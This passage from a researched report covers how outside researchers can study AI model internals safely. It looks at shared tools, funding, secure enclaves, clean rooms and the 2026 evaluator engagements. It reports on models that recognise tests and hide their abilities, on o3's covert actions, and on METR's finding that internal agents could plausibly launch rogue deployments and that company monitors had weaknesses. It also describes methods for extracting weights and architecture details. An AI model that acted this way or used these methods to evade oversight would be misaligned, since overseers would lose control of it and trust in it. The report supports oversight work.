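| Alignment Project (UK-led programme) | Grants | UK government and partners, £27 million | The UK's AI Security Institute and partners | Researchers in many countries | No announced access to internals |

### Ready-made tools for open models

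Training a sparse autoencoder for every layer of a model is expensive, but one group can do it and release the results for others to use. Google DeepMind did this in 2024 with Gemma Scope, which covers Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models. Its successor, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers the entire Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes (110,000 terabytes) of data, which few universities could have done.

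A researcher who downloads these tools can run a prompt through Gemma and see which features are active at each layer. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists several additions, including tools that follow features across layers and versions for Google's chat-trained models. The chat versions are useful for studying refusals, for example, because a model without chat training mostly continues the text. People who don't write code can explore the features on Neuronpedia, as they could with the first Gemma Scope, according to Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*.

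Anyone can use the Gemma Scope tools for any question, but Google decided which models they cover and which methods they use. By the time Google released Gemma Scope 2, the largest set of these tools, its team had already given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and begun to turn to other work. The tools are still useful, especially for checking whether neurons really do as well as features, but they do not cover Gemini, Google's closed family of frontier models.

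### One experiment on the National Deep Inference Fabric

Free tools are little help to a researcher who cannot run the model. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips just to load, which means linking many chips across several machines. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers to see which models researchers studied. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gets 25%. Much better open models existed by then, and the paper suggests that engineering and cost were part of why researchers did not use them more.

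The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared facility that keeps large open-weight models loaded and lets researchers experiment on them remotely. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) In May 2024, the US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University to build it. The computers are at the University of Illinois.

Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give Llama 3.1 the words "The truth is the" and force three neurons to fire strongly, which makes the model produce a word such as "lie" where it would have produced "truth". On NDIF, an experiment like this goes through six steps:

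1. The researcher writes a few lines of code that name the model, the prompt, the layer, the three neurons and the value to give them, which is 10.
2. NNsight turns the code into an "intervention graph", a set of instructions for which numbers to read from the model, what to compute from them and where to put the results back.
3. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF as a text file, and a server passes it to the machines that hold the model.
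4. The model processes the prompt. When it reaches the chosen layer, the software overwrites the three activations with 10 and lets the model continue. If the model is too large for one machine, several machines each hold a slice of the weights and work through the graph together.
5. One machine gathers the results, puts them in storage and notifies the researcher's computer.
6. The researcher's computer downloads only the values that the code marked for saving.

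The weights stay in place, and the results can be tiny by comparison. Llama 3.1 405B has about 810 gigabytes of weights at two bytes each. Its activations at one layer for one token take up about 32 kilobytes, about 25 million times less.

Sharing also saves memory. Ten teams that each loaded their own copy of this model on an ordinary supercomputer would need more than eight terabytes. On NDIF they can all use one copy, and their experiments may last only a fraction of a second. Users also choose their own experiments, so a student with an unusual idea does not need to persuade a grant committee that it fits a theme.

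According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the facility hosts only open models, and only educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator may use its publicly funded computers. The NNsight software is available worldwide. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart built on the same design, so researchers can move experiments between the two with little rewriting. This form of international cooperation requires little from either facility, because they share software and neither has to share its machines.

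### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has so far done little that resembles joint research on closed models, though it seems a natural place for it because its founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, own many of those models. The forum lists workstreams on biology, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, the security of AI systems and companies' safety frameworks, but none on interpretability.

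The founders of the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The forum then took over. In December 2025 the fund announced 11 grants worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. None of the project titles listed in the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions interpretability, though some projects may still include it. Apollo Research's project on detecting scheming in AI agents is the closest in purpose, but it is for "black box" monitors, which do not examine a model's internals.

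The fund's choice of subjects explains much of this. It had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluations of AI agents and synthetic content. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes earlier grants for testing whether models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses or bacteria. These are reasonable things to fund, and a test of virology knowledge is practical because any developer can run it without showing a competitor anything.

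The fund is also small. Its average grant in the latest round was a little under half a million dollars, and the forum has said that the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks. A joint programme on closed models would need new money, which its members could easily afford, but getting their permission to examine the models would be harder. The forum already has a system for its members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, so it could plausibly circulate findings about model internals too.

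### A laboratory that works for several developers

An independent laboratory could examine several companies' models without requiring any company to give a rival access. Transluce and Goodfire both do some work of this kind, but they have different business models.

Transluce, a nonprofit, argued in its founding letter that AI companies have a conflict of interest and cannot be the main judges of whether their own systems are safe. It planned to build open-source tools, apply them publicly to open-weight models so that others could criticise the results, and then take the tools to developers and governments. By March 2025 it had contracts with both to audit frontier systems, according to *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025).

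A reader's comment on the founding letter illustrates what the open tools can do. The reader asked a Llama model how many r's there are in "berry", and the model answered zero. Transluce's interface showed that neurons for currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because the model had treated "rs" as an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. The reader found a plausible cause and tested it using only a public tool, though one success could be luck, and the next step would be to try the same change on other words.

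Goodfire is a company whose investors expect a return. It publishes some research, including its work on neurons, and has partnered with biomedical organisations that want to understand scientific models. Its work inside OpenAI shows that a specialist firm can get access to the internals of closed models. But the client pays for the work and has a say in what the firm studies and publishes.

Another reader of Transluce's letter pointed out a less obvious advantage of using an outside laboratory. A laboratory that runs a test as a service knows how many times a developer has taken it. If a developer submits 20 versions of a model and announces that one passed, the laboratory can report the other 19, which the developer could have left out if it had run a published test itself.

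A laboratory with several clients might also notice the same fault in two companies' models, but each client will want a confidentiality agreement. If the laboratory learned from one company's model that a certain training method produces a hidden aim, and then saw a second company using that method, an ordinary agreement might prevent it from warning the second company. The contracts would have to allow such warnings from the start, perhaps with the first company's name removed.

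### What the US government has funded

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (a US policy organisation), makes three proposals. The government should treat interpretability as a strategic priority and fund basic research on it. Agencies should sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations to look for weaknesses in systems meant for high-stakes uses. Government buyers should prefer more interpretable AI. The memo suggests grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy successful products, but gives no budget.

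In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan took up part of the idea by including a technology programme on interpretability, control and robustness to attack. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was to lead it with the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes the programme that followed, which DARPA announced on 1 June. Eight leading AI companies and AI chiefs from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies attended a workshop in January 2026 to help define the programme's research problems.

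AI Forge funds university projects lasting up to a year. DARPA first described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, and GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a cap of $1.5 million for the first cycle. A US Department of War release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, puts the programme's funding at $40 million, enough for about 26 projects at the cap. The second cycle has four research areas, so an equal share for interpretability would be $10 million, enough for six or seven projects.

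Progress has been slow by the field's standards. In August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

In this programme, "interpretability" also covers more than the study of internals. The first agenda had five interpretability problems. One was to find which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions, and to predict how those mechanisms behave under stress. Another was to explain failures that emerge over many steps "without access to model internals", and a third was how to check scientific work by AI systems that surpass human experts. The second agenda, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, moves the checking of scientific work to a new area and keeps two interpretability problems: predicting failures early and establishing their causes.

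A governing council chooses the projects, and each university may submit one proposal per cycle. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. Researchers should normally release their results under a permissive open-source licence, so people who were ineligible to apply can still use them.

DARPA promises university researchers access to "frontier-scale compute and models", but the published rules do not mention activations or gradients. Applicants estimate how many cloud computing or model credits they need. Ordinary credits for a closed model would let a researcher query it, and computing credits would let them run an open-weight model and examine its internals, but neither would let them examine the internals of a closed model.

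### British money and an international laboratory

Britain's AISI funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the first round received over 800 applications from 42 countries and made 60 grants in eight countries, averaging £450,000 each, with a second round due that summer. Only part of the £27 million goes to interpretability, because the project also funds other subjects, such as ways to supervise very capable systems and mathematical work on learning.

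AISI has a far larger annual budget than its American counterpart, about £66 million compared with $10 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. AISI tests models as well as funding research, and the announcement did not set aside any of the new money for interpretability.

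The Alignment Project is also the closest thing there is to a joint international programme. Granted AI reports that Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes are partners and that OpenAI contributed $7.5 million. But the partners pool funding, and the researchers stay in their own institutions.

A joint laboratory would go further. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project. It would have its own engineers and a lot of computing power, recruit leading experts, and obtain models through agreements with developers. They thought governments need not run it. They also warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them, and that developers might worry that its staff could copy their models.

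The most important weakness in the comparison with CERN is that this laboratory would not own its main scientific instrument. CERN's member states own the accelerator their physicists use, whereas this laboratory would borrow frontier models from private companies. It could train a frontier model of its own, but it would then cost far more and become another competitor in the AI race.

Governments can also interfere with access to models. Reports in September 2026 said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. That month, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. By October, AISI was testing the latest models again, including Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.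 If this can happen to a close ally with a well-funded institute, an international laboratory would need a commitment from the US government as well as from the companies.

### How far behind are the open models?

The best open-weight models are closer to the frontier than they used to be. In tests of hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The comparison covers only one kind of ability. It also covers only released models, so the gap with models that developers are still testing internally is larger.

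Researchers who depend on shared tools are even further behind. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and the tools for studying it, Gemma Scope 2, nine months later, so someone using those tools in December 2026 is studying a small model that is 21 months old.

Open weights are still the best material most outsiders have. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that independent researchers can use open weights to check a developer's claims. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models and has an interest in openness. But most releases leave out the training data, so a researcher may find the neurons behind a strange behaviour without being able to find the training documents that caused it.

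How much a delay of several months matters depends on what the researcher wants to transfer to a closed model. Suppose a university team uses an open-weight model to build a probe that detects whether a model represents its situation as a test, and OpenAI wants to use the probe on GPT-6.2 Astra.

The team's procedure should transfer well. OpenAI can use the same test transcripts, the same code with the layer names changed, and the same checks for false alarms. It can also learn from the team's mistakes, which may save more time than the code does. If the team's probe turned out to detect only the word "evaluation", OpenAI will know to check its own probe for the same problem.

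The probe itself will not transfer directly, because the activation space of OpenAI's model may have a different number of dimensions. Even if the number were the same, training would have arranged the concepts differently. The three neurons that turned "truth" into "lie" in Llama correspond to three arbitrary neurons in any separately trained model. OpenAI would have to train a new probe, and the error rates the team measured would not apply to it.

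The team's conclusion about how often the open model recognises tests is the least safe to apply to another model, even a closed one with similar scores on hacking tasks. A lag of four to seven months is therefore a minor delay for developing methods, but studying one model cannot replace inspecting another, even if the lag disappears.

Limited access to closed models also harms the field. In March 2025, Bau and colleagues complained that research on the internals of reasoning models had concentrated on DeepSeek's R1, although OpenAI had built such models first and theirs were better. Researchers studied the models whose internals they could access. If closed models work differently in some important way, outsiders may spend years perfecting methods for the wrong kind of model.

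### An agreement that would reach closed models

Bau and colleagues proposed that developers offer an interface like NDIF's for their closed models. Experiments would run as they do on NDIF, but on the developer's machines. They also wanted the US standards institute, NIST, to set up a working group on technical standards, which could let researchers run the same program on several companies' models. Bau directs NDIF, and his co-authors include the chief scientists of Goodfire and Transluce. They therefore stood to gain from the public funding they requested, though the idea does not depend on who receives it.

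The software for this largely exists. What is missing is an agreement, and to be useful for research it would have to settle several matters:

- **Operations.** Researchers would need permission to read and change activations and to compute gradients. Credits for ordinary answers would not be enough.
- **Versions.** The developer would have to keep at least one recent model unchanged for perhaps a year, or nobody could repeat an experiment.
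- **Selection.** Someone other than the developer should choose the projects, because a company might turn away the researchers most likely to embarrass it.
- **Publication.** Researchers should be free to publish unflattering results about a named model, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.
- **Costs.** A public programme could pay for the computing, so that developers would have less reason to ration it.

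AI Forge would be a sensible place to try this. It already has public funding, a council that selects projects, well over a hundred universities and a working relationship with eight developers. The government could ask those developers to let researchers spend "model credits" on experiments on activations as well as on answers. The research agreements that the Federation of American Scientists recommends would be a suitable legal form, though AI Forge's nationality rules would still exclude many researchers.

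Developers would want something in return for the extra work and risk. The Federation of American Scientists has suggested favouring interpretable AI in government purchasing, which could provide that incentive, but it concedes that nobody can yet rank models by how interpretable they are. It would be much easier for buyers to check whether a developer lets independent researchers study the model's internals.

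A cautious company might start by giving outsiders access to only the last hidden layer, which provided most of the benefit from internals in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection tests. Outsiders could then build and test lie detectors on a frontier model, but they couldn't trace how it works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, because that computation runs through many layers.

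## How can outsiders examine a model without being able to copy it?

An evaluator who can read and change a model's activations can answer questions that an evaluator who can only chat with the model cannot. But this access also gives the evaluator, or anyone who steals the evaluator's password, more opportunities to take something valuable. Developers worry about their weights, trade secrets and users' conversations.

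Evaluators also have secrets to protect, chiefly their test questions. If a developer sees the questions, those questions may end up in its training data, and the next model will score well without being any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it tested. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluation has to protect both parties' privacy to work well, and that current methods neglect the evaluator's in particular.

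### What a developer could lose

Someone who copies a model's weights has the whole model, without the developer's filters. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This is the closest to a leak through an evaluator among the incidents that Hurel and colleagues list.

A rival who learns a developer's methods can build a similar model without taking any weights. The useful information may be a training recipe, a way of filtering data or the layout of a data centre. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software the company uses to train its models.

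A rival can also imitate a model by sending it many prompts and training another model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this to its models by sending automated queries through the ordinary API.

User data needs separate protection. An interpretability researcher might want to study real conversations, because models can behave differently in tests, but the users never agreed to let an outsider read them. Withholding the conversations does not fully protect users, since models memorise some of the text they are trained on. Researchers have extracted passages of training data from GPT-2 just by prompting it.

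### A cap of one gigabyte a day

Weights are easier to guard than other secrets because they take up so much space. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If the developer lets no more than one gigabyte a day leave the system that holds the model, a thief would need 1,000 days to get all of it. By then the model would probably be obsolete, and the developer would have had plenty of time to notice.

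A thief could cut the copying time to 500 days by rounding each number to half a byte, which often leaves the model usable. A second channel with its own one-gigabyte cap would halve that time again. The cap therefore has to cover everything that leaves the system, including backups and engineers' laptops.

Most research needs to export much less than a gigabyte. A probe's error rates fit into a few hundred bytes, so a developer that returned only finished results could lower the cap to one megabyte a day. Copying out the weights would then take about 2,700 years. The main exception is research that needs activations in bulk. Google DeepMind stored 110 petabytes of data to produce the Gemma Scope 2 interpretability tools, and exporting that much at a gigabyte a day would take about 300,000 years. Anyone who wanted to build such tools for a closed model would have to do it on the developer's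 machines.

The cap on bytes does little to stop imitation, because text takes up little space. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about four gigabytes, or four days' allowance. A rival can also buy answers from the public product without becoming an evaluator. Evaluators' access adds risk mainly when it includes unreleased models, or raw chains of thought or token probabilities, which are better training material than finished answers. Limiting the number of queries and checking them for suspicious patterns are more relevant here than capping bytes.

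Small secrets leak even faster. At one gigabyte a day, or about 11.6 kilobytes a second, a 100-byte note on how the developer mixes its training data would leak in less than a hundredth of a second. Even an interface that returns only "yes" or "no" can reveal one bit per answer, so 20 well-chosen questions are enough to identify one number out of a million.

Some results also reveal secrets unintentionally. A model computes its scores for the next token as **z** = W**h**, where **h** is the last vector of activations, which has *d* numbers, and W is a fixed table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The developer may want to hide *d*, the model's width. But every list of scores is a linear combination of the same *d* columns of W, so at most *d* lists can be linearly independent. A researcher can therefore find the width by collecting lists until every new one is a combination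 of those already collected. If *d* is 8,000, this happens after 8,000 independent lists.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score, 10,000 lists take up two gigabytes, so this attack needs two days under the cap. Charnock and colleagues cite work from 2024 that used token probabilities to recover such details and a layer of weights. A developer can make the attack harder by rounding the scores, returning only a few of them, or keeping them inside its own systems and returning only the results the researcher computes from them.

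### The RUSI framework

The kind of access therefore matters as well as the amount. Hurel and colleagues built their framework around this point in May 2026 for a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project.

The framework distinguishes seven risks. Four of them are theft of the model, reconstruction of its methods, tampering with it and bypassing its safeguards. The others are accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that stays open after the evaluation has ended. The taskforce then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. These are some of its ratings:

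| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of methods | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low |

A "high" rating means that the attack would be much harder without this access, not that the attack is likely. The framework counts imitation as a form of theft, so even ordinary prompting gets a "medium" in the first column.

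The row on reading internals is too broad for interpretability because it covers weights, activations and architecture together. Someone with the weights can copy the model, but someone with only the activations for a few thousand tokens cannot. A developer could cite the "high" rating to refuse a harmless experiment with a probe. Researchers would do better to ask for a separate rating for each operation they need.

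The ratings are also expert judgements, and few of the incidents they are based on involved evaluators. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want to revise them as more data on real incidents becomes available. They also call for common terms for levels of access and shared standards for granting, monitoring and revoking access.

Recommended controls include systems that block data export, logs of every session, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. The cheapest controls may be among the most useful. Stolen credentials and forgotten accounts can undermine any arrangement, but developers can reduce these risks with hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically.

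### A research interface that runs approved analyses

Suppose a university researcher wants to find out whether a closed model recognises tests without mentioning it. The developer could let the researcher send in an analysis and get back only the result:

1. The developer publishes a list of permitted operations and a mock model, which has the same interface as the real one but meaningless weights. The researcher uses it to debug the code.
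2. The researcher writes a program that records activations at one layer on 2,000 transcripts, trains a probe on half of them and tests it on the rest.
3. The developer checks, by hand or with software, that the program uses only permitted operations and returns only the probe's error rates.
4. The developer's machines run the program alongside the model. The activations stay there.
5. The researcher receives the error rates, and the developer keeps a log of what ran.

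NDIF, the American facility for research on open-weight models, already does much of this. But its users may download any activations, so a version for closed models would also need the check in the third step.

Through such an interface, a researcher could train probes, steer the model and compute gradients, as long as these were on the list of permitted operations. Exploration would be harder, because a researcher who receives only error rates will never come across the kind of surprise that helped Cammarata understand his "pr" neuron. He did so by reading and decoding the odd texts that activated it. Researchers will also try fewer new ideas if each one has to wait a week for approval.

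The researcher has to trust the developer to run the researcher's program on the right model and return the true result. The developer can also see the researcher's test transcripts. The developer, in turn, has to trust its own checks, since a malicious program could hide information in the last digits of an error rate.

A simpler interface could be a single switch. In their own work, some developers suppress a model's awareness of being tested, and Apollo Research wants them to offer outside evaluators an equivalent "steerable endpoint". Evaluators could turn on the suppression and see how the model's answers change, without receiving any activations. This would expose very little, but evaluators would also need a second switch that steers the model in a random direction, to check that the first had not merely damaged the model.

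### A secure room on the developer's premises

A developer can bring researchers in to examine the model instead of sending them results. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "clean room" for an isolated physical or digital environment where people can analyse sensitive information with less risk of exposing it.

Before a visit, the developer screens the evaluators and both sides sign a confidentiality agreement. The evaluators get a company computer with no outside connection and a temporary account with access to only the systems they need. They run their experiments while the computer logs what they open. Before they leave, a staff member checks the notes and results they want to take, and the account then expires. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries routinely use measures such as document rooms, escorts and personnel screening.

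This may be the most flexible arrangement for interpretability research. A researcher can look at raw activations, notice something odd, ask an engineer about it and run a new experiment ten minutes later. But colleagues at the researcher's home institution can't check the work, and nobody can repeat it after the visit unless the developer invites them back.

The developer has to trust the visitors, because nobody can inspect what they remember. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. One precaution is a "clean team", whose members see confidential information but take no part in their own organisation's competitive decisions. The evaluators have to trust that the model they examine is the one the company uses. They also have to accept that the company will see from the logs what they suspect.

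Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a looser version of this. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October 2026 six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Not knowing the architecture would seriously hinder some interpretability work. A probe needs only a list of numbers from one layer, but a researcher tracing a circuit has to know how the layers connect.

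### A hardware enclave

A hardware enclave is a protected environment on a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that exists only inside the chip. It also holds a permanent secret from the manufacturer, which it uses to sign a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature to confirm that a genuine chip is running exactly that software, a process called attestation.

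Encryption does not help if the software inside the enclave sends the secrets out. Each party therefore needs to inspect the other's code, but the code may contain trade secrets too. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each party black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which cannot send anything over a network. The whole procedure has seven steps:

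1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares the test questions and the code that scores the answers.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually on rented cloud computers. That party can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
3. Both parties request the signed hash and compare it with the software they expect.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test.
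5. Both upload their real material and code to the enclave.
6. Each reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whoever the parties agreed should have it. They then shut the enclave down.

In 2024, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined tried an early version, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of a secret one, and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes. Computation took just over one, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call. This fits the argument in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) that routine outside scrutiny will need simpler procedures as well as better infrastructure.

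OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the first test with real secrets on both sides took place in 2026. The test used Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on one Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, gave it questions that no model had ever processed, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

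*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that the evaluator could not see Gemini's weights and Google could not see the test prompts. The claim about the prompts depends partly on trusting Google. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together against them, or the chip's secret leaks. In this pilot, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and its services also signed and verified the attestation. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, so AVERI could neither inspect it nor confine it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this, and Trask and colleagues plan to work on these weaknesses.

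The pilot dealt only with prompts and answers, but an enclave could also be very useful for interpretability. An evaluator could use it to train a probe on the real model's activations and take away only the error rates. The developer would not see the probe or the examples used to train it, so it could not train its next model to evade that particular probe. None of the other arrangements offers this protection by default.

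One practical obstacle is that the researcher has to know something about the model's layers to write the analysis, and the 2024 pilot revealed the full architecture. Another is that a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would need at least 13 H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold its weights, and enclaves that span many chips are still under development. The timing of messages between chips could also reveal things about the model, even if the messages are encrypted. Encryption slows the chips by less than 5%, so computing speed is not the problem. In the United States, NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

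### Analysis by the developer's own staff

An evaluator can also examine a model without direct access to it by writing a protocol for the developer's staff to run. The protocol specifies the prompts, the layers, the controls and what result would count as a failure. The staff send back the results, and the evaluator asks for follow-up experiments. In the minimal version, the evaluator gets only a yes or a no. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

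When a developer's staff run experiments for outside researchers, the researchers can request anything the developer is able to do, including experiments on unreleased models, and the developer exposes almost nothing. But the researchers can't explore, because they have to ask someone else to test each hunch. They also depend entirely on the staff's competence and honesty, even though checking a developer's honesty is one of the best reasons to want access to internals.

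The evaluator can reduce this dependence by withholding the answers. For example, the evaluator could send the staff 1,000 transcripts, half of which show a model lying, without saying which half. The staff would return a probe score for each transcript, and the evaluator would calculate the error rate. To make the probe look better than it is, the staff would have to read the transcripts and guess which ones contain lies. The evaluator still could not tell from this method whether the staff ran the probe on the right model.

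### Three levels of access and the EU Code

These arrangements determine how an evaluator reaches a model. Charnock and colleagues address how much the evaluator should be given. Their January 2026 taxonomy separates access to the model, information about it and time to study it, then combines them into three levels.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Depending on the case, this can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match one of their levels to each of these standards, but this is their own reading of the Code, which does not list the operations each standard requires.

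| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, raw chains of thought, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, safety filters that can be switched off | Instructions given to the model, topics left out of its training data, description of its safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens | Also detailed accounts of the developer's tests and settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
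| AL3 | Also activations, gradients and more flexible fine-tuning | Also a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for models much more capable than earlier ones, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the evaluation or when technical tools can protect the model. They think developers could offer AL2 today. Even AL1 would give many evaluators more time than they have had.

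An interpretability researcher gets little from the first two levels. The taxonomy counts reading some activations as grey-box access, but the list of what AL2 provides omits them, so a developer could offer everything on that list and still prevent anyone from training a probe. Hurel and colleagues adopted the three levels but put selected activations in AL2, which seems more sensible because a few activations sent through an interface expose much less than the full access in AL3.

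Apollo Research would go further. In a May 2026 article written with AVERI, it proposes that evaluators get activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or hides its abilities, and that EU guidance could treat this as the state of the art. It also wants outside evaluators to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo does such evaluations itself and would benefit from the rule. But the Code already lists activations and gradients among the access that a developer's in-house evaluators should have where appropriate, so it is hard to argue that the idea is experimental.

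### White-box work on closed models so far

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they knew of no outside evaluators who had piloted white-box access to a closed model. Apollo's experiment with OpenAI's o3 came fairly close, although the researchers edited the text of the model's reasoning and not its activations. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

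Goodfire's assignment to analyse internals at OpenAI comes closer still. Goodfire works as an embedded evaluator, so the arrangement is more like a secure room than an enclave. OpenAI's protection therefore depends heavily on whom it lets in and what they have agreed to keep secret.

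## What did the embedded evaluations of 2026 allow outsiders to see and publish?

In 2026 several frontier developers showed outside evaluators unreleased models, raw chains of thought and internal data, and some also gave them desks. The evaluators learned a good deal about what the models and the companies were doing, and published some of it. They saw much less of the models' activations and weights. Only one announced engagement, Goodfire's at OpenAI, is mainly for analyzing model internals.

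| | Four-company pilot | Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic's top tier | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | February | July | October | November |
| Evaluators | METR | Two people from METR, one from Redwood Research | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, Goodfire |
| Scope | Rogue agents inside each company | Seven questions about one attack | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate task for each evaluator |
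| Time | One month | Six days | Continuing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Internals | Raw chains of thought only | Raw chains of thought only, and no use of the main model | Internal tools, but no model architecture | Checkpoints; analysis of internals by Goodfire |
| Employees | Companies supplied information | Nine researchers | Staff may talk to METR much as to a colleague | Mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved |
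| Funding | METR takes no payment | No payment, about $400,000 in API credits | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment |
| Publication | No company approval, but each could redact its own information | OpenAI could redact non-public information | No veto; redactions in narrow categories | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

### Four companies, one report

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered the month from 16 February. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model due for release, because staff may use a powerful model for months before customers do.

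Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal model and described how it used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report covering all four. Each company chose which of its non-public details the public report could include. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures.

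The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could not block it. METR openly acknowledged making concessions. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment. Because any company could have withdrawn without an announcement, readers can't tell whether every company that began the pilot finished it.

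In separate exercises in 2026, METR staff spent three weeks at Anthropic and three weeks at OpenAI testing the systems that monitor each company's own agents. They found new weaknesses in both companies' systems.

### Six days at OpenAI

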